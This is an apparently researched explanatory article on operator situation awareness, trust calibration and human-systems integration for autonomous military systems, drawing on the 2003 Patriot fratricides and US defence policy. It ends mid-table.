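# Situational awareness and cognitive congruence in human-machine teams with autonomous military systems

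## The design problem, its terms and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

An autonomous military system is a machine that chooses among actions to reach a goal, in conditions its designers did not fully specify. An uncrewed aircraft that plans its own search route is one example. Air-defence software that sorts radar tracks into threats and non-threats, and fires on the threats, comes close to meeting the definition. A trained person, the operator, usually directs or supervises the machine during a mission. The operator needs to know what the machine is doing and why, how far to rely on it in a given situation, and when to step in. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have worked for decades on how to build machines that give operators this knowledge, and they learned much of what they know from accidents.

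### Automation, autonomy and human control

Ordinary automation, such as a flight management system that steers an airliner along a programmed route, performs only the specific actions its designers gave it. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), which came from the office of Mica Endsley, then the service's chief scientist, treats autonomy as an extension of automation, in which more sensors and more complex software let a machine cope with more conditions and take on more tasks. A highly autonomous system would pursue a mission's goals for long periods, under uncertainty, with little or no communication, and would compensate for its own failures. Automation and autonomy differ in degree, and a single aircraft may have a great deal of automation in one function and none in another.

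*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) sets out the usual terms for how much control the human keeps. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had by then worked on and off with the Army's Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years. Under in-the-loop control, people keep certain key functions and make all or most of the decisions. Under on-the-loop control, also called supervisory control, the system runs the whole operation while the operator sets goals, watches, and intervenes when necessary. Patriot offers both. In semi-automatic mode it fires only after a human authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless a human stops it.

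In practice, the two modes differ when the operator fails to act. If the operator is distracted, confused or late, the system holds its fire in semi-automatic mode and may let a real missile through, but in automatic mode it launches a weapon.

### Situation awareness

In a hypothetical case, one operator supervises four uncrewed aircraft. The aircraft search an area of farmland and villages for military vehicles, each choosing its own route. When an aircraft's software classifies an object as a suspected military vehicle, the aircraft reports it and the operator decides what to do.

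To decide well, the operator needs situation awareness. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives as the generally accepted definition one by Endsley and two co-authors, from 2003, with three levels:

1. Perception of the relevant elements. The operator sees that aircraft 3 has twenty minutes of fuel left and has just reported a suspected vehicle beside a barn.
2. Comprehension of what they mean. The operator grasps that aircraft 3 cannot both circle the barn for a closer look and finish its part of the search.
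3. Projection of what happens next. The operator expects that if aircraft 3 stays, the northern strip will go unsearched, and that aircraft 2 could cover it if it turns now.

A screen that shows four fuel gauges and four maps may fully support the first level but leave the operator to work out the other two for each vehicle. The 2015 Air Force report therefore recommends systems that communicate meaning and projections as well as status. It also warns that operators' awareness tends to fall when automation takes over their tasks.

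### Trust and reliability

In a widely cited 1995 definition, Mayer and colleagues describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control that party. In the four-aircraft case, the operator's monitoring is limited because nobody can study four video feeds at once. The operator therefore has to accept some of what the aircraft report without checking it, and trust that they have left out nothing important.

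The Air Force's 2019 sequel to the 2015 report plots trust against reliability in a square diagram adapted from Kelly and colleagues (2003).

| | Low reliability | High reliability |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Overtrust: people rely on the system where it does not deserve it | Appropriate trust |
| Low trust | Appropriate distrust | Undertrust: people leave a good system unused or override it |

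Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's actual reliability. Overtrust, one of the two faulty quadrants, can end in disaster. In one of the sequel's examples, a DC-10 airliner touched down about halfway along a runway at Kennedy Airport, some 50 knots too fast, probably because of a faulty automatic throttle. The crew, who apparently were not monitoring the airspeed, never noticed. Undertrust, the other faulty quadrant, wastes the machine's capabilities, and in air defence it can be just as deadly. Hawley points out that operators who insist on managing each engagement too closely may be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles.

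The square is a simplification because it assigns each system a single level of reliability. The detection software in the four-aircraft case might be excellent over open fields but poor among village buildings, where tractors and trucks park under trees. An operator with one fixed level of trust would then undertrust it over the fields and overtrust it in the village, all within the same hour. For this reason, Hawley wants crews to build trust gradually from experience, case by case.

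### The four tenets of trust

The 2019 sequel treats military use as harder than most commercial use because of expected loss, roughly the chance of failure multiplied by its cost. An autonomous forklift does safe, repetitive, well-understood work. It seldom fails, and when it does, a pallet may fall off. Many military missions take place in dynamic, uncertain and complex surroundings with an enemy at work in them, which makes failure more likely, and lives may depend on the outcome, which makes it more costly. The conclusion is that designers have to address trust from the beginning of the design process, in four areas which the sequel labels tenets of trust:

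- Cognitive congruence and transparency: the system approaches and resolves a problem much as a proficient human would, and, whether or not this is achievable, the human can trace the rationale for its decisions and actions.
- Situation awareness: the system senses and reasons about its own health and its surroundings, and uses this to estimate how well it will perform within its operating envelope, the range of conditions in which it has been shown to work.
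- Human-systems integration: good design gives people natural interfaces that can carry a lot of information, including its qualifications, and that support setting goals and dividing up roles as well as the immediate task.
- Human-system teaming and training: people and systems train together extensively, on normal and on compromised behaviour, until each side has a mental model of the other, meaning a working idea of how it behaves and where it fails.

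The second tenet concerns the machine's awareness, whereas Endsley's three levels describe a person's. A person's awareness can depend on the machine's, because an aircraft that cannot detect ice forming on its camera cannot warn anyone about it.

The tenets correspond to six barriers to trust listed earlier in the sequel, several of which come from a 2016 study by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The barriers are reasoning unlike a human's, solutions nobody can trace, poor awareness of self and surroundings, weak mutual understanding of goals, unnatural communication, and a lack of joint training. The tenets and barriers are considered judgments based on experience with simpler automation, and no experiment established that the four areas are the right ones or that they suffice. Hawley praised the 2015 volume for laying out the human side of the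 problem, but he cited Patriot as evidence that such publications played down how hard the problem is to solve in a working system.

### How Patriot came to run on automatic

Patriot, which the US Army began fielding in 1984, is the Army's main defence against aircraft and shorter-range missiles. Each battery has a radar that sends data to a truck-mounted control station, where two soldiers sit at displays. A battalion command centre coordinates several batteries. Patriot's automatic mode used logic adapted from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, in more cluttered air, where a computer can more easily mistake one object for another.

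Early studies in which Hawley took part found the logic brittle, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, and the first guidance to units was not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement. By Hawley's account, the apparent success made the Army complacent. He wrote a paper in 1992 setting out the known hazards, but it had no effect.

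When the US-led coalition invaded Iraq in March 2003, Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, though crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted about 60 batteries and judged their missile defence a substantial success, reporting that they engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Patriot shot down two of these aircraft, and in a third incident a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy battery.

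### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

The fullest public account of the first shootdown is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's board of inquiry. The Tornado, a British strike aircraft with a crew of two, was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. local time and had just begun its descent from about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They interrogated the track by IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, but received no reply. The track met every criterion for a hostile missile and the rules of engagement allowed self-defence, so the crew fired, killing both airmen.

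The sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The RAF board found that they had about one minute, while Hawley, in 2007, put it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different spans, one from the first symbol and the other from the final classification, but neither account explains its figure. The difference matters to a designer because a crew can check a track's speed or call a neighbouring unit in a minute, but in ten seconds can act only on what the screen already shows.

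*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation traced the misidentification to a failure of the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The RAF board agreed that the transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, but listed this as one of eight contributory factors, most of them on the Patriot side or in airspace planning.

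### The Hornet, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot units began to keep their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before any shot. The software stayed in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Ten days later two US Navy F/A-18 Hornets were returning to their carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that one Patriot battery mistook a Hornet for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that it and the unit it was defending were the target. Each report made the other units more confident that the jet was a missile.

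*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television investigation that relies partly on unnamed Army sources, reports that one of the crews saw a highly credible ballistic missile track on their display, unlike the false tracks they had seen before. It had a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on their own position. The crew could have pressed a tab to see the track's speed, which would have shown whether it was a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone had checked.

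Accounts differ on what caused the launch. Central Command's summary says the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's account, the officer in charge there, the tactical director, said "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only that the batteries should prepare. He did not know, or forgot in the heat of the moment, that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. Once the launchers were ready, nothing else prevented the software from firing, and the first available launcher fired. Riggs's sources describe the same sequence. Hawley's account is more convincing because it explains how a precaution meant to allow a second look failed to do so. Central Command may simply have described the order by its effect.

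The accounts also disagree about what the radar had detected. Central Command said the crews mistook a real aircraft for a missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. In that account there was no missile, and the interceptor, which carries its own seeker, searched for one and found the Hornet, whose pilot was killed. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so the disagreement may never be resolved.

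Accounts of blame also differ. A spokeswoman for Central Command told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley reports that an Army board had recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight, and he calls this hindsight bias. A copy of NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the investigation found that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but it gives no further detail. Hawley insists that the crews did what they had been trained to do. Both accounts could be true if everyday training had come to differ from the written procedure.

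According to Riggs's sources, another battery about 100 miles to the south saw the second Hornet's classification change from an unknown track to an enemy missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they waited, examined the flight data, and held fire. They used the same type of equipment as the battery that fired, but they were farther back and had more time.

### Awareness, trust, design and training

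The Patriot crews' awareness failed first at the level of comprehension. They perceived the symbols on their screens correctly, but each symbol showed a conclusion the system had already reached, and the crews had little other information to help them question it. The battery that shot down the Tornado was working almost alone, because its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States and it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring unit's radio. It had not loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, and the RAF board suspected that the poor communications were part of the reason. The board thought the battery's crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working if they had had a wider picture of the airspace. Procedures existed for flying without IFF, but the Tornado's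 crew did not know that theirs had failed.

Projection was missing in the Hornet case, as the tactical director did not foresee what the machine would do next. The batteries' agreement made matters worse. Two sensors that each err once in a thousand times for unrelated reasons will both err once in a million. But if they err for a shared reason, the second report looks like proof to the people who receive it, even though it adds almost nothing to the first.

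The failures of trust belong in the overtrust corner of the square. Crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, which the RAF summary and Hawley's 2007 paper describe in nearly the same words. There were grounds for caution, but they never reached the crews in usable form. Operational tests had already shown that the software misclassified tracks, and a battery in Jordan had met false missile tracks before the invasion, but the Army did not pass the warning to the units in Kuwait. The two shootdowns made up 18 percent of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, which is the rate that matters to a crew about to fire. Trusting the system could still seem reasonable because there were only two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000.

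Trust in Patriot then gave way to distrust. According to Riggs, the day after the Hornet was lost, one battery's radar displayed fifteen ballistic missiles at once, and its officers, who had authority to shoot, did not believe it. The Air Force took away Patriot's authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave no time to ask for permission, so in Hawley's view this ended Patriot's role in the fighting, though no more of these missiles came.

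Design decisions lay behind the crews' trust in Patriot. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use around the world, but the RAF board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. Automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing and gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley calls the underlying fault "undisciplined automation": developers automated every function they could and left the operators to watch over the rest, with little thought for whether people can do that job. The Defense Science Board said that largely automatic operation suits a heavy missile attack, whereas Patriot was operating where friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

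Training did little to help the crews compensate for these problems. It covered generic threats rather than those specific to Iraq, and did not teach crews to spot false alarms. The Army's board, whose classified report Hawley quotes in part, criticised "rote drills" and judged the system too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts. In Hawley's summary, an automated system operated by an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever the rules require of the operator.

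Hawley has a stake in this reading because he had warned of the danger eleven years earlier. But the RAF board and the Defense Science Board also criticized how crews had learned to trust the system, and the Defense Science Board, like Hawley, recommended more operator control, with displays, software and training to match. The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement, and it now teaches trainees to query the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

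## Bringing human considerations in at the concept stage

Patriot had been in service for about twenty years when the Defense Science Board recommended giving its operators more control. In human-systems integration, a military tries to settle such matters while a system is still on paper. It builds human abilities and limits into the system's requirements, design, staffing and training. *Human Systems Integration*, by Schwartz, Handley and colleagues, traces the process to the US Defense Department's "total system approach" to buying equipment. The operator counts as part of the system, so four aircraft that find every vehicle but send more reports than anyone can read make a poor system.

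*Human Systems Integration*, a web page from the Defense Department (also called the Department of War), lists seven domains, each of which raises its own questions about the four-aircraft example.

| Domain | A question for the four-aircraft case |
|---|---|
| Human factors engineering | Can the operator see at a glance which aircraft needs attention? |
| Manpower | Is one operator enough, and who takes over at the end of a shift? |
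| Personnel | Does the job need a trained pilot? |
| Training | How much practice does an operator need before supervising four aircraft alone? |
| Safety and occupational health | What could injure the people who launch and recover the aircraft? |
| Force protection and survivability | Can an enemy find the control station by its radio signals? |
| Habitability | Can someone work in the station's heat and noise for a whole shift? |

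A decision in one domain often creates problems in another. The U.S. Air Force's 2019 report describes a workstation that displays an autonomous component's mathematical calculations to make the component more transparent. The numbers clutter the screen, so the operator takes longer to find what matters. The service may also have to select and train people who can relate the calculations to what the machine is doing. A decision can also help other domains, as when an intuitive interface reduces the staffing and training a system needs.

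### Why early choices bind later ones

The 2019 report calls for designers to address trust from the start, and its discussion of human factors engineering gives a practical reason. Transparency and situation awareness help operators only through displays, and operators can act on them only through controls. A display can show only what the rest of the system provides, and in the four-aircraft case, engineers could settle most of that before anyone designs a screen. The figures below are invented, but the arithmetic is typical.

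The camera comes first because no later improvement to the display can recover detail that the camera never captured. A military lorry is about six metres long. If each pixel covers a metre of ground, the lorry is six pixels long, which may be enough to notice it but not to tell it from a farm vehicle. At ten centimetres per pixel, it is sixty pixels long.

The data link limits how much information reaches the operator. A small still image of the suspected vehicle might be 50 kilobytes (400 kilobits), which takes four seconds to send at 100 kilobits per second and forty seconds at 10. With the slower link, designers will be tempted to send only a symbol and a position. The operator would then see a conclusion without the evidence for it, as the Patriot crews did.

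Crew size determines how long the operator can spend on each report. If four aircraft each report 15 suspected vehicles an hour, the operator receives 60 reports. At 90 seconds each, checking them would take 90 minutes, so the operator can't keep up. The service can add a second operator, fly fewer aircraft, or make the detectors report less, which will cause them to miss more vehicles. If it does none of these, the operator will start approving reports without checking them.

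Software architecture determines which of a system's internal data people can see. Suppose an aircraft's detector scores an object as 55 percent likely to be a missile launcher and 40 percent likely to be a farm lorry, but passes on only the word "launcher". The operator can't see that the identification was uncertain. To show that uncertainty later, engineers would have to change the detector's output, the message format, the ground software and the display, and then retest all four.

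Architecture also determines where a person can intervene. The Air Force Research Laboratory built a control system for several uncrewed vehicles around "plays", tasks that an operator calls much as a coach does. The operator can steer one vehicle by hand, specify every detail of a play, or give only its type and location and let the software pick the vehicle and route. The operator can also add information the software lacks, such as the target's size or the current visibility, and the software uses it to improve the plan. This works because the planning software accepts partial instructions. A planner that accepts only a search area and returns four finished routes could not use such information, even if the screen had a button for entering it.

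Some limits on an autonomous weapon do not depend on the operator's interface. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) uses a common division of human control into three kinds of measures: limits on the weapon itself, such as the types of target it may attack, limits on where people use it, and interaction during use. The interface matters most when the first two measures fall short or when events during the operation invalidate the plan. It must then let operators achieve their aims, and they need adequate training on it. Puscas expects both requirements to become harder to meet as weapons gain more autonomy, because interfaces and training will also become more complex.

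The 2019 report cites a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 as a civilian warning. The driver was reportedly watching a film while the car's autopilot drove, and the system failed to identify a lorry across its path. The US National Transportation Safety Board faulted the lorry driver for failing to give way and the car's driver for relying too heavily on the automation. It also found that the car's operational design contributed by letting him stop paying attention for long periods and use the automation in ways the maker's guidance and warnings ruled out. Written warnings did not make up for a design that allowed this misuse, and armies rely on written procedures in much the same way, although this driver was a private motorist rather than part of a trained crew.

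Machine learning may make late repairs even harder. According to the 2019 report, the usual practice of adding security after the functional design is complete may fail altogether when training on data supplies part of that design. The same probably applies to explanations and warnings. Engineers can insert a message into ordinary code where the relevant decision occurs, but a trained network may have no such place.

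### From concept to fielding

In the concept phase, the service that wants the system works out what it is for and who will use it. For the four aircraft, planners would talk through missions, including ones that go wrong, with people who have flown similar searches. The 2019 report recommends consulting both experts, who know the difficult situations, and less experienced people like those who will get the job, who show what skills a designer can count on. Human factors specialists then analyse the tasks and the information each one requires. The phase should produce a description of the mission, a division of work between operator and aircraft, and a crew estimate. Once the service has planned a budget and a unit around one operator, adding a second requires new posts, a larger control station and more training places.

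The planners also decide whether the operator must approve an action or can only stop it. Current doctrine leaves room for this to change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. An operator who approves actions needs evidence about the object, while one who monitors them also needs a warning early enough to act on and a fast way to stop the machine. A programme that builds for approval and later changes to monitoring therefore has to redesign much of its interface.

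The requirements phase turns the concept into statements that a contractor must satisfy and a tester can check. The service's requirements staff write them with help from human-systems specialists, for whom the *HSI Requirements Guide* collects dos and don'ts along with samples from approved programmes. "The operator shall maintain awareness" is a poor requirement because no test could show that a system fails it. Three better ones, one for each level of situation awareness, might read:

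1. With all four aircraft flying and one report arriving each minute, a trained operator shall identify an aircraft that has lost its data link within 10 seconds, in at least 95 percent of trials.
2. When an aircraft reports a suspected vehicle, the operator shall state within 20 seconds whether the report comes from conditions in which the detector has been shown to work, in at least 90 percent of trials.
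3. Asked at an unannounced moment, the operator shall name the parts of the search area that will remain unsearched in ten minutes if nobody intervenes, in at least 85 percent of trials.

The thresholds here are illustrative, and a real programme would derive them from the mission. Each requirement constrains the machine as well as the screen. The second requires the aircraft to carry a record of its operating envelope and compare it with the scene below. The third requires the planner to share the aircraft's planned path as well as its current position. Adding an omitted requirement after the contractor has signed means changing the contract, with a new price and schedule.

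During the prototype phase, the contractor builds mock-ups and simulations, and operators from the units that will receive the system try them out. A mock-up can have painted buttons and a hidden person standing in for the software. The trials are meant to reveal problems, such as operators looking at the map and missing a warning in the corner. Moving the warning at this stage takes an afternoon. The phase should produce a tested layout and a list of the data behind every item on it. Engineers then use the list to set message formats and choose the aircraft's processors, which are expensive to change later, so the list is harder to revise than the layout.

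In development, the contractor turns the prototype into a finished product, while the programme manager, the official in charge of the purchase, monitors human-systems risks along with cost and schedule. This phase should produce manuals and a training course as well as working software. The software is still easy to edit, but each edit may now require repeating safety and performance tests, so programmes tend to save changes for a later release. They also tend to explain a confusing display in the manual instead of fixing it, which adds to the training users need.

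After the aircraft are fielded, the unit that flies them becomes the main source of information about how people use them. Its operators report confusions and near misses, and the programme office decides which ones to fix. By then the service owns cameras and radios that it will not replace just to get a clearer picture. Operators have also formed habits around the display's faults, so even an improvement can mislead them for a while.

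### What the US rules require

The main US rule on autonomous weapons, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, give them feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The original 2012 version listed "human-machine interaction failures" among the causes of unintended engagements, along with malfunctions, software errors and enemy cyber attacks, as the Federation of American Scientists noted that year. The interface provisions set minimum aims but no time limits or error rates, so "readily understandable" has to be translated into tests, just as "maintain awareness" does.

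The directive applies to fewer systems, and at a later stage, than its title might suggest. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The four search aircraft fall outside this definition because they only report, although another unit might fire based on their reports. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should cover the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it.

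Timing is the more serious gap for human-systems integration. When the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, Michael Horowitz, an official there, told Breaking Defense that it did not cover the science and technology phase, which includes laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments. A programme must pass the directive's reviews to leave that phase, but by then engineers have already chosen cameras, radios and message formats for their experiments, and a successful experiment creates pressure to keep them.

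Defense Department Instruction 5000.95 covers human-systems integration in all kinds of purchases. *Human Systems Integration (HSI)*, from the Pentagon's acquisition university, DAU, quotes its central rule that the programme manager must plan for and carry out human-systems integration "beginning early in the acquisition process" and throughout the product's life. The manager must also bring the service's own specialists into the teams that develop and review the programme. SAE International's *SAE6906A Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2023) is the matching standard for contractors and covers design through disposal. It numbers each "shall" statement so that a programme can pick the ones that suit its size and urgency and write them into a contract.

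Human readiness levels can show whether this work is keeping pace with the technology. The scale, a US national standard that the Pentagon has adopted, runs from 1 to 9 and is modeled on the better-known technology readiness levels, which track how close an invention is to working in the field. At the low levels, researchers are still establishing what people will need from the technology. At the middle levels, representative users try out prototypes, and at the top, operators have used the system successfully in real missions. The two scales are most useful together. If the four aircraft's detector is at technology level 7 and the operator's station is at human level 3, the machine can find vehicles, but nobody has yet shown that a person can supervise it. A manager who sees only the technology level may think the system is nearly ready.

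It is partly unclear whether these rules still apply after the policy changes of 2025 and 2026. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still described Directive 3000.09 as US policy. On 5 June a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to have become public since, so the 2023 text is still the one to design by. The evidence that Instruction 5000.95 still applies is indirect. The Pentagon's human-systems page still cites it as policy, and the page uses the department's new name, so it has been edited since September 2025.

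### Practice in 2025 and 2026

A policy that calls for early attention to human considerations does not guarantee it in practice. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the ten said that their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, which date from 2021 and cover verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after fielding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and do not have the force of an instruction, and that some projects were at an early stage. Ten officials' accounts of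 their own work cannot be generalized to all of the Pentagon's AI projects, but the gaps they reported in requirements matter because omissions cost the least to correct at that stage.

A shortage of specialists is part of the explanation. Officials told the auditors that they would do better with more access to people who know the guidelines. In 2023, the division that handles education on the guidelines could hire ten people, but it had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, and the department was unlikely to fill the rest.

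RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study sponsored by Army Futures Command, describes a further obstacle for the Army, which has to fit AI into soldiers' existing working relationships. In the best small units, one soldier can recognise another in the dark by silhouette and gait, and the best staffs absorb their commander's style over time. According to the study, civilian experience should help but will need substantial adaptation. A contractor cannot learn these working habits from a requirements document, which is an argument for having soldiers work with prototypes early.

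In *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2020), Tharrett, Pittaluga and two colleagues, all serving officers or sailors at the Naval Postgraduate School, made a similar complaint about the "Hyper-Enabled Operator", a special-operations project to feed soldiers information from sensors and uncrewed vehicles. They thought its designers had not properly considered how much information a person can take in. They warned of overloaded users and wasted money, and wanted sensors, weapons, computers and radios all designed around the interface. They argued from military experience and earlier research, and did not run an experiment to compare such a design with the existing one.

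### Early integration and urgent fielding

Critics of a long design phase object that soldiers may die while waiting for better equipment. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the general point in September 2026 when he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, saying, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report, cites estimates that drones cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. A year-long analysis may describe a threat that has already changed. The command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

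The casualty estimates are good evidence that drones matter and that delay does harm. They do not show how much of the delay comes from human factors work, as opposed to funding, manufacturing or legal approval. Hegseth's memo of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone equipment concentrates on other causes, which ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises as permission to connect to networks, access to radio frequencies, and repeated safety and legal reviews. The memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay against the risk of use, and it allows interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. It counts delivery of a system as a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, with the right personnel, policies, permissions and training. Several of those conditions are part of human-systems integration, though they are not labelled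 that way. One of them, personnel, came up early in planning for the Autonomous Warfare Command, where the planners' first milestones, due on 4 December 2026, included directing the services on career fields for robotics.

Many specialists reply that human factors work can proceed in short cycles instead of one long study at the start. A team can give operators a rough version, watch them use it, fix the worst problems and repeat. The engineering instruction that the Department of Defense (2023) excerpts for human-systems specialists already calls for "frequent and iterative end user validation" of features and usability under defined operational conditions. Short cycles also reveal needs that analysis misses, because people often cannot say what they need until they have used something that lacks it.

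No controlled comparison supports either starting early or working in short cycles, such as one between two similar programmes that brought in operators at the concept stage and after the first prototype. The case for starting early rests on accidents, expert judgement and the fact that hardware is harder to alter than a screen. Accidents are a biased sample, since hurried programmes that turn out well are not investigated. The case for short cycles rests largely on software practice, where mistakes do little harm and the next version is a few weeks away, but mistakes in a weapon may be more serious. Short cycles also help only if someone acts on the results. Operational tests had shown before 2003 that Patriot misclassified tracks, but crews still went to war with the problem unresolved.

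Separating decisions by how easily a programme can reverse them resolves much of the dispute. Operators and programmers can improve layout, wording, alarms and many procedures in short cycles, probably more than a long study would. But these cycles cannot add pixels to a camera or capacity to a radio that the service has already bought in quantity. In the four-aircraft case, a programme with little time could spend its first few weeks on the camera, the link, the crew and what the detector passes on, then give operators a rough display and rebuild it with them every month.

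## Working out what the operator must know and decide

A programme that spends its first weeks on the camera, the data link, the crew and the detector's output must know what the operator needs from each. Goal-directed task analysis starts with what the operator is trying to achieve, whereas engineers are tempted to start with the data they already have and find room for it on a screen. Endsley's *Determining SA Requirements* describes the method as an analysis of the goals an operator must accomplish, the decisions that lead to those goals, and the information those decisions require.

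### From goals to information

Ordinary task analysis records what people do, such as the forms they fill in and the switches they set. Haffaci (2021), writing about ship pilots, contrasts this with the goal-directed method, which looks at what the pilot wants to achieve. This method suits machines that don't exist yet, because new equipment changes tasks far more than goals. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) includes a guide to the method by Debra Jones and Endsley, who use navigation as an example. Pilots navigate very differently in an automated cockpit and in an older one, but in both they need to know where they are and how far they have strayed from their course.

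Slightly condensed, the guide's procedure is:

1. Analysts read manuals, job descriptions and performance standards. They need to follow the experts' jargon, but should not decide in advance what the goals are.
2. They interview experienced people one at a time, for two hours at most. Two interviewers work better than one, because one can check the notes while the other asks questions.
3. They sort the notes into a tree of goals and subgoals.
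4. Under each subgoal they write the decisions it calls for, and under each decision the information it requires at the three levels of awareness.
5. They take parts of the tree back to the experts, revise it, and repeat this until it is complete.
6. They send the result to a larger group of experts and watch operators at work. If an operator looks for something that is missing from the tree, the analysts find out why.

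Experts often answer at only one level. When a pilot says she needs "altitude", which is a reading, the analyst asks what she uses it for. She may be comparing it with her assigned altitude and with the height of the ground. An intelligence officer may instead name a judgement, such as the enemy's strengths, and the analyst then asks which facts he bases it on.

Decisions go into the tree as questions, and the guide advises against yes-or-no questions. It gives "how will enemy courses of action affect friendly objectives?" as a good example because answering it requires combining several facts. The guide doesn't follow this rule strictly, since its own example from an Army intelligence officer's job is "Can I safely deploy my assets?" However, the information listed under that question (cover, terrain, weather, the enemy's likely response) suggests that the real question is how safe a deployment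 would be.

The method is weaker for new systems because nobody has done the job yet. For the four-aircraft case, the nearest experts are probably crews who fly one remotely piloted aircraft and air traffic controllers who keep track of many. Both will describe needs shaped by their present equipment. The finished tree also doesn't rank its contents, so designers must still work out which items matter most at a busy moment.

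### One decision worked through

In the four-aircraft case, the operator's overall goal is to give the commander a reliable account of the military vehicles in the area. One subgoal is to establish what each suspected vehicle is. Aircraft 3, with twenty minutes of fuel left and a northern strip still to search, has just reported a vehicle beside a barn. The operator must decide which aircraft, if any, should take a closer look, and for how long.

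| Level | What the operator needs to know |
|---|---|
| Projection | When aircraft 3 must leave to get home safely; what will go unsearched under each choice; whether the vehicle is likely to move before another aircraft arrives |
| Comprehension | How far to believe the report in these conditions; whether a closer look would settle the matter; how much flying time each aircraft can spare |
| Perception | The image, its time and position; the detector's score for each type of vehicle; every aircraft's position, fuel and task; cloud, light and wind; the commander's priorities |

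Filling in the table from the top helps because each projection shows which facts it depends on. For example, to know when aircraft 3 must leave, the operator needs its fuel, its distance from home, the wind and the required reserve. Software can calculate the departure time from these and display it.

Telling the operator how far to believe the report is harder. That depends on the detector's scores and on how well the detector has performed among village buildings. No sensor on the aircraft measures that past performance, so somebody has to load results from earlier tests into the system before the mission. Predicting whether the vehicle will move is harder still, and the best source may be the operator's own knowledge of how such units behave, or a call to the intelligence staff. The table therefore identifies a calculation for the software, a data set for the testers and a subject for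 the training course.

### What the operator and the aircraft must know about each other

The table treats the aircraft mainly as a source of information, but they also do part of the work, so the operator has to keep track of them much as one would a colleague. The U.S. Air Force's 2019 report sets out matching lists for the human and the machine, adapted here to the example.

| Level | What the operator must know about the aircraft | What the aircraft must know about the operator |
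|---|---|---|
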